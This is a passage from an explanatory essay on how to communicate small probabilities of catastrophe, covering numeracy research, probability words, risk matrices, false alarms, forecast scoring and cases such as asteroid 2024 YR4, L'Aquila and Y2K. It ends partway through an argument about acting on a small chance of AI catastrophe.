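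Most of the later attempts described here did not reproduce the effect. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* reports that people's politics influenced how they read the data, but no more so among the more numerate. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several other failed replications, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. In 2017, Kahan and Peters responded to early claims that the effect did not replicate. In 2023, Stagnaro and colleagues ran a new study that took account of concerns about the earlier replications and still didn't find the effect.

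In another experiment, 1,500 Americans interpreted figures about the health effects of lockdowns, vaccines, face masks and other responses to COVID-19. The researchers had expected people's politics to bias their answers, but found no evidence that it did, or that numerical ability encouraged such bias. These subjects were fiercely political in the United States, so the result is hard to explain by indifference.

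It is therefore doubtful that skill with numbers makes people worse at reading politically unwelcome data. The 2012 survey result could still be correct, because the survey measured people's concern, not how accurately they read a table. But Kahan's explanation for that result now has much less support. Numeracy probably does little to settle political arguments about a risk, and it may not inflame them much either.

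These studies covered climate change, nuclear power, guns and COVID-19, so they don't establish how numeracy relates to views about AI. If people's concern about AI depends little on their politics, there is little political gap for numeracy to widen. That could change if one party or social group made fear of AI, or indifference to it, part of its identity.

### Errors that remain among numerate people

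Many experiments on small probabilities used university students, who usually do well on basic numeracy tests. Yet students in Haifa who learned the odds from experience gave rare outcomes little weight, many students in Vienna declined fairly priced insurance against a rare loss, and Oxford students judged human extinction much as the general public did. Basic numeracy evidently doesn't prevent these responses, though more numerate students may have done somewhat better than their classmates.

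In the Haifa experiment, participants who didn't know the odds and had never seen the rare outcome had nothing to calculate with, however good they were at arithmetic. The same is true of a numerate householder whose only information about floods is that her street has never had one.

Numeracy should help more when someone does state the odds. A numerate person can work out that a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is about 5% over 50 years, or that Hazards A and B have the same expected loss. More numerate people also tend to respond more to differences in probability, so they should be more likely to notice when an expert raises an estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, though dread might weaken their response. But they can't calculate whether the expert is right, which is often the main thing people disagree about when a catastrophe has never happened.

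Teaching people numeracy might not give them all the advantages that numerate people already have. Nearly all this research compares people who already differ in numeracy, and they may also differ in other ways, such as education or confidence. Coleman and colleagues' short lesson in expected loss didn't lead people to give human extinction a higher priority, and it may have lowered their estimates of its probability. Better arithmetic could therefore make some people less worried about a catastrophe, which would be an improvement only if they had been overestimating the danger.

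## Words, numbers and comparisons for a small chance

Officials can't raise the public's numeracy before the next warning, but they can choose how to state the chance. They might use a word such as "unlikely", a number, a comparison with another risk, or the chance over a longer period. Words alone do badly in tests. Giving the chance over several years instead of one has the best evidence of affecting what people do.

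### The odds behind "serious possibility"

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had approved the wording, what odds the board had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he personally put the chance at about 65%. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

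Kent then asked the rest of the board the same question, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had worked on the sentence together and agreed on it without discovering that they disagreed about the risk. This alarmed Kent more than the official's misreading had.

He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale to prevent this. They first tried 11 phrases but decided that intelligence was too inexact to justify such fine distinctions, and settled on five.

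| Phrase | Chance | Range allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He gave up on printing the scale in every report. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

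The scale is of little use for unlikely catastrophes because its lowest phrase stops at 2%. A 1 in 1,000 chance falls below that, where the only entry is "impossibility". Kent's rule was that writers should call an event "possible" when nobody could estimate its odds, and never add "barely" or "distinctly". This usefully separates a small chance from an unknown one, but only for readers who know the rule.

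### How readers interpret the climate panel's words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also gives its probability words official meanings. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understood the words as intended. They asked 223 people from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the intended probability, and the lowest and highest probabilities they thought could have been meant.

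One group had no guidance. A second could open the official table of meanings at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence. The table below gives the median best estimates for the first two groups combined and for the last two combined.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Word alone in the sentence | Word and range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
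| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no number, readers' median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely" and more than three times the official limit. A quarter of readers also took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The official table helped only a little. Excluding "more likely than not", which is easier to interpret, readers' ranges fitted the official ones 13.5% of the time with the table and 6.1% without it.

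Printing the range in the sentence worked better, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Those 41% were still wrong even though the range was on the screen. Some readers may have given their own view of the climate instead of the authors'. Others may have been confused by double negatives, such as a statement that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent, though Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

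The pattern also holds outside Illinois and in languages other than English. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numbers brought their answers closer to the official meanings and made interpretations more alike across languages.

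When a chance is small, an estimate shifted toward 50% is too high. A government that calls a disaster "very unlikely" could therefore lead people to think it is much more likely than officials do. If vague language were the reason people neglect catastrophes, we would expect them to underestimate the chance instead.

Other experiments point the other way. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková showed people a spread of possible outcomes and asked them to complete a sentence about what was "unlikely". People tended to choose values at the very top of the spread or beyond it, which would hardly ever happen. Someone asked for a number might say "unlikely" means 33%, but still use the word in conversation for things that don't happen.

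One remedy is to change the official meanings to match ordinary use. Budescu and others derived new ranges from the answers of Americans and tried them on British and Australian readers. About 40% of these readers' estimates fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. This would make the words easier to understand, but it wouldn't help with very small probabilities. The IPCC's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it applies to both a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in 200 million chance.

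A number doesn't clarify a vaguely described event either. The IPCC, for example, wrote that an ocean circulation is very unlikely to undergo a "large abrupt transition" this century. Budescu and colleagues point out that readers may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt, as well as about what "very unlikely" means. They advise writers to define the event before giving its probability. The same advice applies to any warning about a "catastrophe", since one reader may picture a thousand deaths and another the end of civilisation.

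### When the outcome is grave

People also tend to read the same probability word as a higher number when it describes a worse outcome. Psychologists call this the severity effect. When a forecaster calls a flood "unlikely", for example, people may assume a higher chance if the flood would destroy a village than if it would cover an empty field.

The effect of severity is hard to isolate because grave events are usually rarer than trivial ones, and people take rarity into account when they interpret a word. "A slight chance" of a headache sounds more probable than "a slight chance" of a brain tumour because headaches are more common. Weber and Hilton (1990) studied probability words in medical settings and found that people's interpretations depended on both how common they thought a condition was and how serious it was. Harris and Corner (2011) varied the severity of an event's consequences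 without changing how common it was. People still took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was severe.

There are at least two plausible reasons. A listener may think it safer to overestimate a grave danger than to underestimate it, or she may assume that nobody would mention a disaster unless it had a reasonable chance of happening.

Speakers also adjust their words to an event's severity, which can push the listener's estimate back down. If people expect a forecaster to use stronger language about a hurricane than about light snow, they may discount the hurricane warning. In an experiment cited by Budescu and colleagues, Patt and Schrag (2003) found that communicators and their audiences interpreted probability words differently and that the severity of the event influenced both. Patt and Schrag suspected that the public might underestimate the probabilities in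 IPCC reports. The severity effect has good experimental support, but that doesn't mean the public overestimates the probability in every grave warning.

A number makes clear what chance the speaker meant, but people can still feel differently about that chance. Windschitl and Weber (1999) found that context can change people's sense of certainty even when they read an exact percentage. People also give a stated 1% chance more weight in their choices when the outcome is frightening.

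### Comparisons with other risks

Most people have trouble grasping the difference between two very small probabilities. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant. Readers judged plants about equally safe even when the risks differed a hundredfold. A comparison with another risk, such as death in a car accident, did not reliably help by itself. People began to distinguish between the plants only when they had fuller descriptions of several situations with different probabilities.

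Kunreuther and colleagues favour the explanation that some quantities are difficult to judge in isolation. Most people know whether a man 2 metres tall is tall because they have met hundreds of men, but they have no similar experience with a chance of 1 in a million. A bare figure for car accidents only gives them a second number they may have no feeling for. But if they read descriptions of driving on an icy mountain road and on an empty road in daylight, with the odds of an accident on each, they can use their sense of those situations to judge where the plant's risk falls between them.

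This is good evidence that a single comparison may not be enough, though people in an experiment have to read what they are given. An editor might cut a paragraph about icy roads from a news story.

The choice of comparison can also mislead. A reactor might pose a lower yearly risk of death than driving, but people control their own cars and dread reactors, so a nuclear company that makes this comparison may seem to be dismissing their objections. In a manual for chemical plant managers, Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988) ranked types of comparison by how acceptable they expected the public to find each one. They put comparisons with the same risk at another time near the top and comparisons with unrelated risks near the bottom. When Roth and colleagues (1990) tested the ranking, people's judgements didn't follow it, so it is hard to be confident about which comparisons will offend.

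### The chance over many years

Scientists usually give the probability of a flood for one year, but people live in houses for much longer. Cumulative probability is the chance that an event happens at least once over a stated period. If p is the chance in one year and the years are independent, the chance of escaping the event for n years is (1 − p)^n, which is how Hazard B came to have a 95% chance of 50 quiet years. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

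1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 1% yearly flood and a 30-year mortgage, this is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%.

| Period | Chance of at least one 1% flood | Chance that Hazard B happens at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 30 years | 26% | 3.0% |
| 50 years | 39% | 4.9% |
| 100 years | 63% | 9.5% |

Multiplying the yearly chance by the number of years works well when the answer is small, as the last column shows, but fails when the answer is larger. It would make a flood with a 1% chance each year certain within a century, when there is a 37% chance of going a century without one. The common name "hundred-year flood" encourages this mistake.

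The formula also assumes that the yearly chance is known and stays the same. That can be badly wrong for a hazard whose probability rests on judgement. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that some danger exists, and that if it does, it will strike in one year out of ten. The chance for next year is 1%, just as for the flood. But the chance over 30 years is just under 10%, because the danger will never strike if it doesn't exist. Putting 1% into the formula gives 26%, almost three times the correct figure.

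#### Seat belts

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) put the chance of dying on a single car trip at about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury at about 1 in 100,000. Few people would wear a seat belt for odds like those. But over a lifetime of about 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed rises to 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury rises to 33%.

People who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favourably than people who considered the figures for one trip. However, the study measured only attitudes. A driver who favours seat belts must still remember to fasten one on every trip, and nearly all trips end safely.

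#### Whether the effect lasts

The obvious worry about stating a risk over a longer period is that people who see an uneventful year after each decision may come to ignore the number, as participants ignored the stated odds in some experiments on learning from experience.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested this with online games in which participants started with $95 or the equivalent in an invented currency. One participant in 100 played for real money. In each of 15 rounds, participants either paid a small premium or took a 1% chance of a large loss. Half read that the chance was 1% in one round, and the other half read that it was 26% over 30 rounds. After each round, everyone saw whether the loss had occurred.

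In the second experiment, which described the loss as a flood, 62% of people who saw the one-year figure bought insurance at the start, compared with 77% of those who saw the 30-year figure. The advantage of the longer period was about 12 percentage points in the first and third experiments. It did not clearly shrink as rounds passed without a loss.

In the first experiment, which didn't mention floods, uneventful rounds still made people less cautious, much as they had in other research. The share choosing protection fell equally in both groups, by about 1 percentage point a round, so people who had read the 30-round figure remained more likely to choose it.

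The effect was weaker, at about 6 points, among people who lived in flood-prone parts of the United States. Most of them (72%) bought insurance even with the one-year figure, which left fewer people to persuade. In this group, the advantage of the 30-year figure also disappeared in the round right after a flood. More of the people who had seen that figure were insured by then, and insured people tended to drop their cover right after a flood, perhaps because they thought another was less likely so soon.

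Another experiment varied the period over which the risk was stated. The risk was always 1% a year, and 56% of people who saw it stated that way bought insurance in the first round.

| Period | Chance over the period | Extra people who bought insurance in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 14 points |
| 10 years | 10% | 16 points |
| 30 years | 26% | 17 points |
| 200 years | 87% | 17 points |

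Nearly all the gain came from extending the period from one year to five. Differences among the four longer periods were not statistically reliable. This fits the idea that some people treat 1% as zero but take 5% seriously. Chaudhry and colleagues offer another explanation, that people respond to a larger probability but respond less when it covers a longer period. In either case, officials gain nothing by using a 200-year period, which is irrelevant to any homeowner.

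It is less clear whether the longer period helps people decide well or merely frightens them into buying. The 30-year figure still raised purchases by about 13 percentage points when the premium was nearly three times the expected loss, so it encouraged people to buy at a poor price as readily as at a fair one, though some buyers may have disliked risk enough to want the insurance anyway. One safeguard is to print both the yearly and the 30-year chance. Flood-prone residents who saw both bought insurance about 3 points more often than those who saw only the yearly chance, and about 2 points less often than those who saw only the 30-year chance, though these differences were not reliable in every analysis.

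The experiments lasted 15 rounds in a single sitting. They make it more plausible that a 30-year figure would remain effective through 15 dry winters, but nobody has shown this.

### Ranges and trust

Experts are rarely sure that a small probability is exactly 1 in 1,000, but they may hesitate to give a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear is justified in five experiments with more than 5,000 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read statistics such as unemployment figures, with or without an indication that the number was uncertain.

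When a number was given with a range, people noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Trust fell more when the text said only in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. Experts who want to admit uncertainty should therefore give a range, which is also more informative.

Readers seem to take the width of a range into account. In the IPCC experiment, some people saw narrower ranges than the official ones. For "very unlikely", the lowest and highest values they thought possible were typically 12 percentage points apart, compared with 20 among people who saw the official range.

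The findings on trust may not fully apply to catastrophes. An unemployment rate might be between 4.1% and 4.3%, and a reader loses little by ignoring the difference, but a judgment of the chance of disaster might range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and an opponent can quote whichever end suits the argument. Such a wide range is an honest statement of the uncertainty, but researchers have not tested its effect on trust in the same way.

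### The United Kingdom's grid

The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, presents dozens of risks together on a grid. The 2025 edition uses five levels of likelihood (below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%) and five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic. Officials place each risk according to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of the event.

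The grid fits on one page and shows likelihood and impact separately, so a rare disaster doesn't look the same as a frequent mishap. It also defines each likelihood level with numerical limits, which prevents the confusion Kent found.

But the lowest and highest levels are each bounded on only one side. The lowest likelihood level includes both a 1 in 600 chance and a 1 in 6 million chance, although the first is 10,000 times as likely. The highest impact level has no upper limit. The grid is therefore least informative in the corner that contains the most unlikely catastrophes.

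A risk's level also depends on the period its probability covers. Hazard B has a 0.1% chance in one year, which would put it in the lowest level, and a 0.5% chance over five years, which would put it in the next level up. A reader who overlooks the period could easily think the danger had grown.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such grids can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose one impact level covers 100 to 1,000 deaths. A 4% chance of 900 deaths has an expected loss of 36 deaths, while a 6% chance of 150 deaths has an expected loss of 9. Both risks have the same impact level, but the second is in a higher likelihood level, so the grid ranks it higher. Cox found that this problem is worst when severe events are less likely than mild ones, as is usually the case with disasters. A grid can then do worse than ranking the risks at random.

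Finally, the grid gives each risk only one position. A pandemic could kill thousands of people or many millions, with a different chance of each, and a single reasonable worst case leaves out anything worse. Kaplan and Garrick's curve would show the whole range, but it takes more explaining. Officials can reasonably use the grid to decide which risks to examine first, but it is a poor way to tell the public how much one catastrophe matters compared with another.

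### One risk in four forms

Suppose engineers think the dam above a town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year (an invented figure).

| Statement | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "The dam is very unlikely to fail this year." | Quick to read, and doesn't imply more precision than the engineers have | Readers may take it to mean anything from almost zero to one in three |
| "The chance that the dam fails this year is about 1 in 1,000, and probably between 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000." | Tells readers what the engineers believe and how sure they are | Many readers can't judge whether 1 in 1,000 is large, and some will treat it as zero |
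| "The dam is a tenth as likely to fail this year as the river is to flood the high street, and ten times as likely as the newer dam up the valley." | Gives readers two local risks to place it between | Works only if they have a feeling for those risks, and says nothing about how much worse a dam failure would be |
| "The chance that the dam fails at least once in the next 50 years is about 5%." | Matches the time people may live in the town, and may get past the habit of ignoring very small chances | Depends on the yearly chance staying the same, and could make an expensive precaution look better than it is |

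A notice to residents could combine the second and fourth statements: "The chance that the dam fails is about 1 in 1,000 each year, or 5% over 50 years." It should also give the number of homes the water would reach and the time people would have to get out, because none of the four statements includes the size of the loss.

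## False alarms and false reassurance

Suppose engineers tell a town that its dam has a 5% chance of failing in the next 50 years, and 50 years later the dam is still standing. This was by far the most likely outcome, but some residents will say that the engineers raised a false alarm. Most correct warnings about unlikely events are followed by no disaster, so people who judge each warning by what happened next will conclude that most of the good ones were wrong. Officials who expect this criticism may prefer to reassure everyone. Their reassurance will usually seem correct, but occasionally people will die because they relied on it.

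### The arithmetic of unfulfilled warnings

Suppose a forecaster warns of ten independent events and correctly gives each a 10% chance. The probability that none of them happens is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, so all ten warnings could easily be false alarms even though her estimates were right. If she issued 100 such warnings, about 90 should be false alarms, and a much lower number would suggest that 10% was too low.

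If one of these events fails to happen on a single occasion, that is also very weak evidence against the forecaster who warned of it. If a rival puts the chance at 0.1% and you start out equally confident in both forecasters, your confidence should shift only slightly toward the rival.

| What happens | Probability if she is right (10%) | Probability if he is right (0.1%) | Your confidence in her afterwards |
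|---|---|---|---|
| One event doesn't happen | 0.90 | 0.999 | 47% |
| Ten such events all fail to happen | 0.35 | 0.99 | 26% |
| One event happens | 0.10 | 0.001 | 99% |

One disaster would almost prove the forecaster right, but it would take 29 outcomes in a row without one to make the odds 20 to 1 that she was wrong. People in laboratory experiments relax after far fewer uneventful rounds, even when they know how likely a bad outcome is.

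### Scoring forecasts over many cases

A fairer way to judge forecasters is to score them on many events. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the measure that now carries his name. In its usual form for yes-or-no events, p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

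Lower scores are better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen, while a rival who gave it a 0.1% chance scores 0.000001. If the event does happen, she scores 0.81 and he scores about 0.998. He does better whenever nothing happens, but if the true chance is 10%, her long-run average will be 0.090 and his will be 0.0998. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

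The long run can mean a great many forecasts, though. The rival would still have the better score 35% of the time after 10 forecasts, 11% of the time after 50, and about 6% after 100.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. The expected penalty for a wrong probability is the square of its distance from the true one. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and someone says 1 in a million, the penalty averages about a millionth of a point per forecast. Some forecasters instead use a logarithmic score, which gives a much larger penalty for calling an event nearly impossible, but only if the event then happens.

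Neither score works for an event that can happen only once. If it doesn't happen, whoever gave the lowest probability scores best, even if they gave the matter no thought. If the event is human extinction and it does happen, nobody will be left to calculate the score. The best available substitute is to score the same people on questions that resolve sooner. A good record on those is some reason to listen to them, though skill at predicting next year's events may not carry over to unprecedented ones.

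### Do false alarms cost trust?

Tornado warnings provide the best evidence from real emergencies, because forecasters issue many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

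Simmons and Sutter found that the harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit from earlier warnings, so the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by warning less often to avoid false alarms, or by accepting more false alarms to warn earlier. Their evidence on trust is indirect because they used casualties to stand in for people's response to warnings, as Black and Ashley point out in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings*.

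Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning about how they had responded. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other precautions. Yet they didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. Nearly 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. A county's actual rate also didn't predict its residents' ratings once the researchers accounted for other factors. False alarms that people haven't noticed seem unlikely to reduce their trust in warnings. Perhaps people react to false alarms without keeping count, or perhaps the counties differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution.

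A later and larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the same link. A county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people in the southeastern United States took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. The study used four surveys with 4,162 respondents, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference.

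People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, about 41% described it as a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, while 35% described it as a warning that nobody should have given. A few people in the second group said that forecasters had lied. Forecasters can do little about the first kind of false alarm, but they could perhaps persuade some of the second group that the warnings were reasonable.

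#### An experiment with icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, controlled the number of false alarms directly. Students decided on each of 60 simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of virtual money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. The researchers varied how high that chance had to be before a computer advised students to salt. The last two columns are derived from details in LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

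| Chance at which the computer advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Total cost of always following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The cheapest advice to follow was wrong almost two times out of three. The advice in the bottom row had the fewest false alarms but was the most expensive to follow, and an official trying to avoid looking foolish could easily choose it.

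Students who received the most false alarms trusted the advice less and made worse decisions. But reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% made no reliable difference. Telling students the probability of a freeze helped more. With the 20% rule, those who saw the probability followed the advice more often and made better decisions than those who saw only the recommendation. Their trust was also higher (2.83 versus 2.42 on a six-point scale), though that difference could be due to chance.

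All four versions gave false alarms more than half the time, so the experiment can't show how people treat a source that is usually right. The stated chances, from 8% to 51%, were also far higher than those of most catastrophes. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, people who saw a probability of around 20% salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was worthwhile. Stating a probability may therefore protect a forecaster's reputation but make some people less careful.

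False alarms probably do some damage, but there is little evidence that people stop listening to warnings after a few of them. LeClerc cites hurricane research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would evacuate again. Officials may worry about this effect more than they need to. In *Deaf Ears*, Mackie (2016) suggests that emergency agencies may play down a threat or delay a warning because they fear the public will tire of hearing about it.

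### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Astronomers soon calculated that it had about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate had climbed to 3.1% by 18 February 2025, but a week later it was close to zero.

Astronomers rate such objects on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 (no hazard) to 10 (a certain collision that would cause a global catastrophe). The rating depends on both the chance of an impact and the damage it would do. 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Apophis, the asteroid that worried astronomers in 2004, reached level 4, the highest rating ever according to WTTW News' *Will Asteroid Hit Earth 2032* (2025). Its peak impact probability, 2.7%, was slightly lower than 2024 YR4's, but it is more than five times as wide.

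The probability rose because of the way astronomers calculate it. Early observations can only narrow an asteroid's future position to a long region of space. Suppose this region is 100 Earth-widths long, the Earth lies inside it, and every position in it is equally likely. The chance of an impact is then about 1%. If better observations shrink the region to 40 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 2.5%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. If the next observations shrink the region further and the Earth falls outside, the chance drops to zero.

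Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reports that a NASA specialist calculated in January a 70% chance that the impact probability estimate would pass 1%. An estimate can be likely to rise without being too low now, because a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall. If an estimate of 1% has an 80% chance of rising to 1.25% and a 20% chance of dropping to zero, its average future value is still 1%.

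On 29 January, when the estimated chance of impact was 1.2%, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) told the public that such probabilities often rise at first and then quickly fall to zero, as this one later did. ESA repeated the explanation when its own estimate reached 2.8% on 18 February. It also advised its European partners to mention that a 1% chance of impact is a 99% chance of no impact. NASA said little in public at first and declined to publish maps of where the asteroid might hit.

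New observations halved the probability of impact on 19 February. By 25 February it was 0.001%, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), and the asteroid was back at level 0. Astronomers later used the James Webb Space Telescope to estimate its width at about 60 metres, and concluded that it poses no threat to the Earth for the next century.

None of this shows that 3.1% was wrong. Binzel, who devised the scale, says in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat* that the asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and the probabilities in between measured what astronomers didn't know. If 32 asteroids reached 3.1%, we should expect 31 of them to miss. Borzych expects two new telescopes to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers can find now, so the public will probably hear more of these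 warnings. The agencies' explanation could then cause trouble if people conclude from it that the probability always collapses, and so ignore a warning about an asteroid that is going to hit.

### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months in early 2009. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, claimed that he could predict larger ones from radon gas, and people in nearby Sulmona panicked in late March over an earthquake that never came. The national civil protection agency called its scientific advisers to a meeting in L'Aquila on 31 March. In a phone call that investigators recorded, the agency's head described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public.

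The agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave a television interview just before the meeting. He said that scientists saw no danger because the small tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists reject that reasoning. Although one of the scientists said at the meeting that a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out, residents mostly heard the reassurance.

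On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives of some of the dead testified that their families used to spend the night outdoors after strong tremors, but had stayed in bed this time because of what officials had told them.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution had argued that they assessed the risk superficially and gave false reassurance, but many reports abroad said that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014, finding that the reassurance had come from De Bernardinis. It upheld his conviction but cut his sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in 2015.

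Officials would have done better to say that a large earthquake was still very unlikely but much more likely than usual, and that people in old masonry buildings had reason to be careful. Stephen Hall's *Nature* article *Scientists on Trial* (2011) cites an older study of other Italian earthquake zones, where a major earthquake followed within days of about 2% of medium-sized shocks during swarms. Other estimates are lower.

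If they had given the chance as 2%, though, their warning would have been justified but would still have had a 98% chance of looking like a false alarm. De Bernardinis's unjustified reassurance had the same 98% chance of looking correct, and nobody holds an inquiry into a reassurance when no disaster follows.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, experts warned that this could disrupt banks, power grids and hospitals. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and the Commerce Department estimated the total for the United States at roughly $100 billion. When 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people decided that the warnings had been a hoax.

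The quiet New Year was almost no evidence that the Y2K problem was imaginary. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real problem had a 40% chance of causing serious disruption without repairs and a 1% chance with them. A quiet day was then 99% likely if the problem was real and the repairs were good, and 100% likely if the problem was imaginary. Someone who considered both explanations equally plausible on 31 December should have considered them almost equally plausible the next morning.

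To tell them apart, we need to know what happened to systems that nobody repaired. Engineers who set clocks forward in tests found real faults, and some were still there in 2000. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But the economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that had done much less suffered few serious problems.

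Quiggin's comparison is better evidence than the fact that the day passed quietly, but it isn't conclusive. Places that prepared late often relied less on computers and could install software that others had already paid to fix. Most likely, the fault was real and critical systems were worth repairing, but some of the money spent on minor ones was wasted.

### Explaining a quiet outcome in advance

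Anyone issuing a warning should explain beforehand that the event may not happen, because the same explanation sounds like an excuse afterward. If the chance is 10%, the warning could say, "This probably won't happen, but there is a one in ten chance that it will, so we are asking you to prepare."

If people can reduce a danger, the warning needs to give the probability of harm both with and without action. An engineer might say that a system has a 40% chance of failing without repairs and a 1% chance with them. If the system is repaired and doesn't fail, that is what she predicted, and anyone who doubts the 40% estimate can ask to see the tests behind it.

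A crank could also make these statements, since he can always claim that his warning was consistent with nothing happening. A serious warner therefore has to add something that could count against her. She can name the next observations that will change the estimate, say roughly when they will arrive, and describe what would lead her to withdraw the warning. ESA did much of this when it said that the impact probability would fall to zero if the Earth left the region of the asteroid's possible positions. The same practice would help anyone who expects to revise a forecast, including a predicted date for transformative AI.

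None of the experiments described here tested whether such explanations preserve trust when the predicted disaster doesn't happen, and 2024 YR4 is only one case. The evidence for stating a probability is better, but LeClerc's students sometimes took a low probability as a reason to do nothing. When he gave people both the probability and a recommendation, they did better overall than people who had only a temperature forecast, without taking more unwarranted risks. A warning about a 1 in 1,000 chance should therefore also tell people what to do and why such a small chance justifies the effort.

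## Arguing from a small chance of an enormous loss

Anyone who asks the public to act on a small chance has to explain why it is worth the trouble. With AI, the usual explanation is that the loss would be enormous. People who want governments to reduce the danger of an AI catastrophe argue roughly as follows:

1. The probability of the catastrophe is at least p.
2. The loss would be enormous.
3. Society should give a risk priority in proportion to its expected loss.
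4. Something affordable would lower the probability.

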